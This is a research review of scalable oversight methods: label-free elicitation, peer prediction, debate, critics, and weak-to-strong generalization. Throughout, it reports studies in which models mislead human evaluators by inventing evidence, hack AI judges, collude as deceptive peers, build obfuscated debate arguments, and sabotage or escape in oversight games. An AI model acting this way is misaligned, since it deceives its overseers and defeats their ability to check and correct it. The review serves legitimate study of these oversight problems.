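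The researchers then trained the model on its own labels. On checking solutions to school maths problems, it reached 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the corresponding figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, it reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% after training on ordinary human labels. Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

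In the test most relevant to overseers who know less than the model, the task was to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. People got about 60% right, and the method got about 80%, the same as training on correct labels. The model's most mutually predictable labels therefore followed the truth here rather than human opinion. The method did no better than chance in another test, where the researchers decided to prefer poems that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem pointed to that rule.

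Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much of the gain needs no elaborate search. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between asking it directly and prompting it with many correct labels. Feeding its own predictions back as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100%. On the blog posts, the model scored about 75% when asked directly and about 78% with correct labels, so there was little hidden knowledge left to elicit.

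Shrivastava and colleagues also found problems with the original evidence. The consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the correct labels to decide which answers had to match, so one obviously false answer could reveal the labels of the others. When they ran the published code on the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, results from training on correct labels improved by about 10 points, while most of the simple label-free methods didn't improve. They didn't test internal coherence maximization at that size. They see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to elicit superhuman knowledge, because the methods may fail where a false human belief is both consistent and salient.

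### What the model finds coherent

Pretraining supplies the information that the missing labels would have provided. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proves that searching for the most coherent set of answers amounts to penalizing description length, as measured by the pretrained model. Coherence here is the joint probability that the model gives to the answers, and a set of answers with probability 2^−b takes b bits to describe. The method should succeed when the model's prior closely approximates the process that generates the correct answers.

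Description length matters here too. When developers also have N correct labels, the penalty in this theory for a way of answering that takes b bits to describe is roughly √(b/N), measured as a share of accuracy. If a model pretrained on human writing needs 400 bits to describe the truth about some subject and 100 bits to describe common opinion, then with 10,000 labels the penalties are 20 and 10 percentage points. Common opinion wins unless the labels show it to be wrong on more than a tenth of the questions, and without labels there is no evidence against it.

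Stress tests suggest that this is a practical problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested label-free prompting, label-free probes of a model's internal state, and training on easy labelled questions in the hope that it would carry over to hard ones. In one test, the prompt stated that a character agreed with a particular solution to a maths problem, chosen regardless of whether it was correct. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for most methods. When the chosen solution had extra punctuation instead, accuracy fell by at most 5 points for most of them. Even without an overseer's labels, the methods were influenced by what somebody in the prompt believed.

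In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. All the methods except one kind of ensemble gave labels that followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts. Combining many probes, or adding some labelled easy questions, helped only in some cases. The researchers did not test internal coherence maximization, but they tested a similar method that uses less compute and performs about as well on ordinary benchmarks. They warn that developers may not notice such failures in real use, because label-free methods are most valuable where nobody has the answers to check them against.

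### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction, a method from economics, replaces the overseer's verdict with a comparison between several models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A small model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant that supplied the help earns

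log P(other answer | its answer) − log P(other answer)

If the AI's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, the AI earns 2 bits. The expert never judges whether an answer is right, so flattering the expert earns nothing. The comparison resembles questioning two provers separately, except that the score rewards information instead of punishing contradictions.

If all the models share the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is provably an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by lying while the others are honest. This equilibrium also gives each model at least as much reward as any other. If the priors differ, the guarantee is approximate and requires many models. For multiple-choice questions with four options, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts at plausible-looking values (a tolerance of 0.1, a 95% guarantee and a combined bound of 2 on how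 much answers reveal and how far priors differ). Free-form answers require far more.

The experiments used much smaller groups. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers that peer prediction had ranked. The expert had only 135 million parameters, but the retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more than retraining on a 7-billion-parameter judge's verdicts did. In separate tests, judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was over 100-fold. Qiu and colleagues say this is because an expert that can't work out the answer itself relies more on the participants, so an honest participant helps it more.

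The scores' correlation with accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The theorems cover only a model that lies alone. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half of the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models usually still scored higher. Copies of one model that had all learned to simulate the same overseer wouldn't need to coordinate their deception, because each copy's mistakes would help to predict the others'.

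## Whether AI help lets overseers keep up with the model

Peer prediction can work without an overseer who knows the answers. The other proposals need one, and she must label plans correctly even when only the model understands them. ARC assumed that AI assistants would help her honestly. Researchers have since proved theorems about how much a weak judge can learn from stronger AI systems, and tested whether people and smaller models judge better with such help.

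### Learning from data and learning by inquiry

Gradient descent changes the predictor's parameters in whatever way improves its forecasts, while the AI-assisted overseer learns through experiments and arguments that people can follow, even if AI systems do most of the work. Christiano and colleagues see no reason why the two processes should need the same amount of computation to acquire the same knowledge. Either might be more efficient, depending on the kind of knowledge.

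ARC illustrates this with protein folding. It is very plausible, in ARC's view, that training a more powerful future version of AlphaFold would take much less computation than training a model that can also explain, step by step, why a particular protein folds as it does. In the extreme case, biologists would get their best results from large networks and know nothing about them except that their predictions were good.

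ARC wants a method that takes only slightly more computation than training the same system without safeguards, preferably with an overhead that grows more slowly than the system does. Otherwise developers would have a strong incentive to skip it. Suppose training the predictor takes 1,000 units of computation and developers will spend another 10% on the overseer's assistants. If assisted inquiry needs three times as much computation as gradient descent to reach the same knowledge, matching the predictor's knowledge would take 3,000 units, and the overseer has 100. She needs only the knowledge that bears on the diamond, but she may not be able to pick it out in advance, because a fact about transistors seems to have nothing to do with diamonds until a plan exploits it.

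ARC presents this as plausible but has not measured it. It accepts that its counterexample would fail if groups of people doing science could learn anything that gradient descent can learn. But ARC couldn't see how to argue that they could, or how to refute a sceptic who simply answered "no" each time someone asked whether people could discover a particular fact. Human inquiry might also be more efficient than gradient descent in some cases. If the predictor worked with atoms, for example, ARC thinks people might outdo gradient descent by working out how atoms make up familiar objects.

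Developers could also train the assistants alongside the predictor, so that both learn about the world together. The assistants would then have less to rediscover, and the difficulty would be conveying their knowledge to the overseer in a form she can check, for example through debate.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable debaters will each point the judge to the weakest step in the other's argument, so she should never have to follow a whole one.

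In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe 2020 experiments in which people debated physics problems under these rules. They fixed several loopholes, such as ambiguous wording, but one remained. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The honest debater presents the test and a proof that it works. The dishonest debater argues that the number is prime because it has no factors below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. The honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake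 somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof of the test. As the debate moves to smaller and smaller steps, every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, and so is almost every step she checks in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to cause trouble, since the honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. The judge had no such clue in their physics arguments. To build an argument of this kind, a debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. She argues that the subclaim supports her answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After enough rounds, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything. Honest arguments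 about the same problems could look just as complicated. Two had reached about 30 subquestions with less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to favour the honest side.

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. If the conclusion could be false only when at least 100 steps were false, 44 random checks would expose a false conclusion 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive several mistakes. They believe many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither.

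This is close to ARC's worry about protein folding. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write an argument that a layperson could check in a reasonable time, because her confidence comes from concepts and instincts built on experience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about computation. An AI can reach an answer through a short computation even when an argument that people could judge would be too long for it to produce.

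### Protocols that prevent obfuscation

One solution is to make debaters write out all their reasoning. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest side can then win using not much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computation. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is, so a person checking a long contract, for example, would read only a small, fixed number of sentences. But the models must be able to write out a complete argument in which careful people would accept every step.

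*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which most of the argument is never written out. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a person judges the last one.

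Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, so the estimate is off by only ten points and the prover gets little reward. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some estimator can always hold a dishonest prover to small average gains, using a bounded multiple of the prover's computation. An honest prover can also win if it can answer every subquestion correctly and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong, for some small number ρ. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works,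 the conclusion that most of them do has a ρ of 4. A conclusion that needs all of 100 subclaims to be true has a ρ of 100.

The proof's bounds grow quickly. When ρ is 4 and the debate is five levels deep, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1 in 4,096. The estimator has to keep a dishonest prover's unearned gains below that. The proof's bound on the estimator's computation grows with the inverse square of those gains, which multiplies it by about 17 million. Well-trained debaters might need much less computation. Three new co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, also repaired the theorem in a revision dated July 2026, fixing an error that came from the earlier definition of stability.

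The prover loses the debate if it cannot find a stable argument for its claim, even if the claim is true. This stops obfuscation from working, but it also means the overseer cannot learn some of what the model knows.

Both protocols assume two debaters of comparable ability who really oppose each other. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this unrealistic and design proofs for a single AI. These work when a small share of wrong human judgments would not change the answer. If the answer can tolerate errors in 1% of the judgments, a person has to make on the order of a hundred, however many the full computation would need. They also cite a proof that no such method covers every computation. When an answer depends on every judgment being right, someone has to check them all.

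### Whether judges do better with help

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results, according to a review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates about a passage of text did not make judges more accurate. Debate worked better in 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but without hidden information it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), human judges made many of their errors in consultancies because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

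Carro and colleagues' own study involved 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about their topic. In the debate condition, each person picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then picked again. Smaller or older AI models also served as judges. The table shows how often judges chose the true statement. The AI judges in the table had no beliefs added to their instructions.

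| Judge and type of help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and then a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72% | 48% |

Debate helped people, but 58% accuracy is a modest result when guessing would be right half the time. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence after a debate or group deliberation were right 75% of the time, and they made up 28% of the judgments. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. When the researchers instructed it to hold a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate, so the arguments didn't correct the belief.

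A critic is a simpler form of help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that model-written critiques had already helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their work was harder to criticize. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model wrote a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was right. The judge could see both the problem and the solution. In the baseline, the stronger model defended its solution without a critic.

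In three of the five pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong ones. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of trusting them. Elasky and colleagues treat this condition as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, the judges did much less checking when they had a critique. A single critique was nearly as useful as a longer debate.

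Help seems to work best when it directs the overseer to something she can verify. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced the adversarial debate with a joint effort to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that the judge could check. Judges' accuracy rose by 12.9% on average, and by up to 27.5% in some conditions. When a defendant doesn't respond, US courts have to check whether the plaintiff has met the legal requirements for winning. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for this review that cites documents for each recommendation. A reviewer with enough time could have found the same documents, but the assistant reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34% compared with unassisted review, with the largest gains on requirements that demanded extensive searching.

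None of these studies measures how help holds up as the model pulls further ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate this with four games in which a weaker AI guards against a stronger one:

- finding the killer in the party game Mafia
- judging a debate
- spotting sabotage hidden in computer code
- preventing a simulated escape

Researchers gave the models chess-style ratings and measured how skill in each role grew with general ability. Stronger judges did better in debates, while stronger debaters were no better at fooling judges. In the sabotage game, the attackers gained more from general ability than the guards did.

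Engels and colleagues then considered a model rated 400 points above its guard, a gap at which the weaker chess player expects to win about one game in eleven. Developers could use a chain of intermediate models, trusting each one before it oversees the next. With the best number of steps, the probability that every step succeeded was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for sabotage and 9.4% for the escape, and it fell further for stronger models. Long chains are fragile because the probabilities multiply. Four steps with an 85% chance of success each have only a 52% chance of all succeeding. The reported probabilities are extrapolated from lines fitted to models that are now old, and the debate game assumes that the debaters don't cooperate to deceive the judge.

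### Training that makes answers more convincing

A judge who is right most of the time can still train a model badly, because training finds and rewards the wrong answers she accepts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on rewards designed to reflect human approval, then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to check each answer about a long text and 10 computing or engineering students ten minutes to check each program.

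After training, people approved of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. When the reward imitated earlier human evaluations, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers about the texts, up from 41.0% before training. Their overall error rate in judging programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence and to write less readable programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try. Evaluators with more time might have caught more of these errors.

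AI judges have the same weakness. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school maths problems, using other AI models to judge whether each answer was right. A 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of the smaller trained model's answers at the start and 91% at the end, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. But even this judge accepted a solution whose last line added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Across twelve combinations of model and judge, training against a judge never improved accuracy by more than four points. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less by the end. Wang could not establish whether the gap in ability between model and judge also mattered.

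A model in training can learn to fool its judge, but a critic can slow this process. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. When the model also learned to criticize its own solutions, the judge remained about as reliable as before, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap in peak accuracy.

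The critic could fool the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Limiting critiques to 150 words restored the balance, but left out detail that might have helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to players fooling the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

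Debate is supposed to protect the judge by giving both sides the same skill at persuasion. A lone assistant has no opponent, so the overseer has to judge its honesty some other way.

### The gap that remains

In these experiments, help works when the overseer lacks something an assistant can show her, such as a document, a bug or an arithmetic mistake. ARC's concern is knowledge that nobody can show her this way, which the experiments don't test because researchers need questions with known answers to score the judges. The experiments are therefore evidence that assistance can close the easier part of the gap between overseer and model.

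Even there, some of the difficulty remains. An overseer who could not tell whether a program worked now has to tell whether the critic is right about it. This is easier if the critic offers a test she can run, but not if she simply trusts the critic. Developers also have to stop the critic from exploiting her, and a word limit that worked for one judge may not work for another.

The remaining mistakes also matter for the penalties meant to keep a reporter from simulating the overseer. Those penalties work only if the overseer makes few predictable mistakes, and the models that Wen and Wang trained found their judges' mistakes without anyone pointing them out. Even the more lenient of ARC's estimates allowed fewer than one error in 10,000 labels, whereas Carro and colleagues' most confident human judges were wrong on one question in four. Those judges were assessing unfamiliar topics, and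 developers would choose questions that their overseers can answer more reliably. But that choice would leave out questions about the plans that only the model understands.

Under the theorems, the safest response to those plans is to refuse any that the AI cannot justify. A vault owner following this rule would turn down the transistor attack if her debaters were competent, but she would also turn down sound plans whose justification depends on physics that nobody can break into steps she could judge. As the model's knowledge outgrew hers, she would refuse more of its good plans, while a competitor who trusted the camera footage could use all of them. This would put her at the kind of competitive disadvantage that ARC wanted to avoid.

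## Whether stronger or combined supervisors are copied less

Most experiments on AI help for overseers measure the accuracy of the overseer's verdicts, but not how many of her remaining mistakes the trained model will repeat. A model that repeats all of them is an overseer simulator, however good the overseer is. Since 2023, researchers have studied how many mistakes get repeated by using a small AI model as the supervisor and a larger one as the student.

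### Measuring what a student copies

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the method at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels for a task, and this became the weak supervisor. The supervisor then labelled new examples, mistakes included, and they fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for what the student could do. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how far the student gets from the supervisor's level towards that ceiling:

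PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the ceiling model 90% and the student 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. A student that only imitated its supervisor would also answer 70% correctly, so its PGR would be zero.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) does not measure how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student copied. If a supervisor gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, one student might keep all 700 right answers and correct 100 mistakes, while another might lose 60 of the right answers and correct 160 mistakes. Both students get 800 questions right, so they have the same PGR, but the first repeats 200 of the supervisor's mistakes and the second repeats 140.

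Burns and colleagues therefore also measured how often the student agrees with the supervisor, with a separate figure for questions the supervisor gets wrong. That separate figure can overstate copying, because when there are only two possible answers, a student that makes its own mistake on one of those questions also matches the supervisor. If the ceiling model misses 50 of the 300 questions, up to 50 of the repeated mistakes may have nothing to do with imitation.

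### The first results

The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in the computation used to pretrain them. Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the size of the gain depended on the task:

- On 22 sets of language questions, plain training recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% with the largest students.
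- On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. Passing the labels through models of intermediate size helped.
- On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never more than 20%. This is the task closest to how developers train assistants.

A student that was always correct would agree with its supervisor only when the supervisor was right, so their rate of agreement would equal the supervisor's accuracy. After plain training, agreement was often noticeably higher, so the students were repeating some of the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students repeated fewer of them than smaller students, although they had more capacity to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models,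 at least with limited data.

Students also copied more as training went on. When the student and supervisor differed greatly in size, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment, which the researchers could find only by checking the correct answers, would have raised PGR on the language questions by about 15 points. They expect plain training on unlimited data to end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

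The best results on the language questions came from adding a confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the label contradicts it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made the student agree with the supervisor less, mainly where the supervisor was wrong. In a few cases the student matched the correct answers more often than the labels it was trained on. The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training with smaller students, and it works only if the student's own first guess is usually better than the label.

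### Which errors a student inherits

A result from 2024 by Charikar and colleagues explains part of this. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, extend it to several supervisors. They consider a student that can learn only certain patterns of answers, and that training brings as close to the labels as those patterns allow. The supervisor's error, measured as mean squared error, then has two parts. The student reproduces the part that fits its patterns and drops the rest. For this kind of student,

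supervisor's error − student's error = error the student cannot reproduce − error the student would make on correct labels

Suppose the supervisor's error of 5 consists of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1, and the student's error would be 2 even with correct labels. If the student can reproduce only the smaller part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than its supervisor's. If it can reproduce only the larger part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher. Li and Cai construct two cases with these totals, in which equally accurate supervisors leave the student with errors of 3 and 6.

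If a student would make no errors when trained on correct labels, it outperforms its supervisor by exactly the amount the two disagree after training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related guarantee for models that output probabilities. Under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. Disagreement is an attractive test because developers can measure it without knowing any correct answers. But without correct labels, they cannot check the assumption that the student would make no errors when trained on them.

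*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three reasons from earlier work why a student might not copy its teacher's errors: it has more capacity than the teacher, it trains under a heavier or different penalty on complexity, or it stops training before it has absorbed the errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses early stopping in a simple network. The student first learns the parts of the teacher's answers that are about as complex as the true pattern, when it has barely begun to learn the other parts.

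A penalty and an early stop both work by making the supervisor's errors too hard to learn in the time or size available, so the protection fails if the errors are easy to learn. Christiano and colleagues hoped to get the same effect by penalizing description length and computation.

### Strengthening the supervisor

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger supervisors led to higher PGRs on the language questions and chess puzzles, but students also agreed more with supervisors closer to their own size. So a stronger supervisor can make fewer mistakes while its student repeats a larger share of them. For example, if a student repeats half of one supervisor's 300 mistakes and 80% of a better supervisor's 100, the number of repeated mistakes falls from 150 to 80.

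Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the supervisor help from the stronger model. This is the setting closest to an overseer with AI assistants. Two copies of Qwen-14B argued for opposite answers to each question over three turns. Qwen-7B then learned from correct labels to answer the questions with the transcript in view. It labelled new questions, again with transcripts in view, and a third copy of Qwen-14B trained on those labels. In some versions, the labels were the averaged predictions of four small models. The table shows the PGR for each kind of supervisor on science questions (SciQ), reading questions (BoolQ) and everyday reasoning (CosmosQA).

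| Supervisor | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small model, no help | 44% | 51% | 30% |
| One small model with a debate | 50% | 56% | 39% |
| Four small models, all with the same debate | 53% | 59% | 39% |
| Four small models, each with a different debate | 76% | 69% | 57% |

The differences behind these percentages are small. The gap between the unaided supervisor and the ceiling was between 2.3 and 3.9 points of accuracy, and the last row improves on the first by about one point or less. On a fourth task, predicting preferences, even the ceiling model was right only 50.8% of the time, and guessing gives about 50%, so the PGR of 70% on that task means little.

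Lang and colleagues always measured the gap from the unaided supervisor, so the figures also combine the supervisor's gain from help with the student's gain over the helped supervisor. On SciQ, the best student scored 92.6% and the ceiling model 93.4%. If the helped supervisors scored 92%, the student recovered less than half of the remaining gap. If they scored 90.5%, it recovered almost three-quarters. Lang and colleagues don't report how often students repeated the helped supervisors' mistakes, so the experiment shows that better labels make a better student but not that help makes the supervisor harder to copy.

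The kind of help mattered. When a single copy of the strong model argued for a randomly chosen answer, or against the answer the small model preferred, the student did about as well as with no help. The supervisor's own ability matters too. Kenton and colleagues found that a third turn of debate helped a judge they had deliberately weakened but not their standard judge, while *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) reports that debate helped only judges above a certain level of capability.

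### Combining supervisors

Most of the benefit in Lang and colleagues' experiment came from using four different debates. Four models that read the same debate can all be misled by the same bad argument, and averaging them doesn't remove that mistake. Models that read different debates are less likely to make the same mistake. Shared errors, as opposed to supervisor-specific ones, also limited the value of a hidden pool of overseers.

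Burns and colleagues had separated the two kinds of error in an experiment with very simple models. They represented science questions as lists of numbers taken from inside a pretrained model. Each supervisor used only the first part of the list, while the student used all of it, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. It copied most of the supervisor's mistakes and hardly improved on its accuracy. They then trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's error rate. The student could not predict which labels were wrong, and it became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

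A third version added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used the first 300 numbers. The student reached roughly the accuracy this supervisor had before the flips. It averaged away the random errors and kept the predictable ones, as it would with labels from a large pool of supervisors.

In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce shared mistakes by building supervisors one after another. Each new model trains mostly on the words earlier ones got wrong, and more accurate models get more weight when the group chooses the next word. The researchers tested this with supervisors of 3 billion parameters and a student of 7 billion, on school science questions (ARC) and questions about how one quantity affects another (Quartz).

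| Accuracy | ARC | Quartz | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 54.0% | 81.3% | 61.7% |
| Its student | 56.7% | 85.0% | 62.9% |
| Combined supervisors | 57.0% | 85.2% | 64.0% |
| Their student | 58.7% | 88.1% | 65.0% |
| Student with correct labels | 59.4% | 88.8% | 65.9% |

Combining supervisors improved the student's accuracy by 2 to 3 points. It improved the supervision slightly more, so the student's lead over its own supervisors shrank on every task, for example from 2.7 to 1.7 points on ARC. But the gap left to recover shrank faster, so the student's PGR, measured from its own supervisors, rose from 51% to 71% on ARC, from 49% to 81% on Quartz and from 28% to 53% on maths. Part of each student's accuracy came from the correctly labelled examples that the supervisors had used, because Agrawal and colleagues also trained the student on them.

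Combining supervisors helped least when they labelled questions harder than those they had learned from, which is where overseers would most need the help. When the supervisors learned from easy ARC questions and labelled hard ones, the student's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 46.7%, compared with 51.2% for a student trained on correct labels. The method finds the group's mistakes by comparing answers with correct labels, which it had only for easy questions, so it would miss a mistake that all the supervisors make only on hard ones.

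Other ways of combining supervisors have a mixed record. Agrawal and colleagues describe the gains in earlier experiments, including those in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), as limited. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) combined three small models from different families, which were 64% to 65% accurate on CosmosQA. Two simpler methods of combining them did no better than the best single supervisor, while a method that estimates how much to trust their labels did significantly better. Carro and colleagues found that panels of AI judges did not improve on single judges overall. When the judges on a panel were copies of one model, wrong positions persuaded the other judges at least as much as right ones.

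### Deciding which supervisors to trust

Li and Cai show that weighting supervisors by how often they agree with each other, or by how few errors they make, can fail. A supervisor with large errors may be the best one to learn from if the student cannot reproduce those errors, but weighting by accuracy alone would nearly exclude it.

Disagreement among supervisors shows how their errors differ but doesn't reveal the error they share. Li and Cai construct two worlds where each of two supervisors gives the same answers and only the truth differs. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has an error 3 lower than that supervisor's in one world and 1 higher in the other. The best mixture gives the first supervisor three-eighths of the weight in one world and five-eighths in the other. Unlabelled data is the same in both worlds, so no amount of it can show developers which one they are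 in.

A limited number of correct labels can resolve the differences that remain between the students of the various supervisors. The number of labels needed depends on how many such differences there are, which is at most four for five supervisors, and it does not grow with the size of the student's internal representation. This is encouraging for developers who can check a few answers carefully. However, the proof covers only students that learn a simple readout from a fixed representation, so it does not apply to full fine-tuning of a language model. It also requires correct labels for the same kind of question the developers want the student to answer, and nobody has such labels for plans that only the predictor understands.

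### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often use the supervisor's labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the main model to get high scores. Like a model trained against a judge, the main model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Using an ensemble of reward models, and taking the average or lowest of their scores, should leave fewer mistakes to exploit. Lang and colleagues mention two 2023 papers on this idea. Coste and colleagues state in their title that ensembles "help mitigate overoptimization", and Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in theirs that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

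As with a hidden pool of overseers, combining reward models doesn't remove the mistakes they share. A model that tries many answers will eventually find one that every reward model in the group overrates, and training will then reinforce similar answers.

Weak-to-strong experiments mostly stop before training another model against the student. Burns and colleagues, for example, measured how well students predicted people's preferences. They list as an open problem whether a student with a high PGR (performance gap recovered) would hold up as a reward model under such training.

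### How alike different models' mistakes are

How much an ensemble helps depends on how far its members' errors overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this overlap that allows for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, should agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A value of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance would produce, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to answers, and counts two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as a disagreement.

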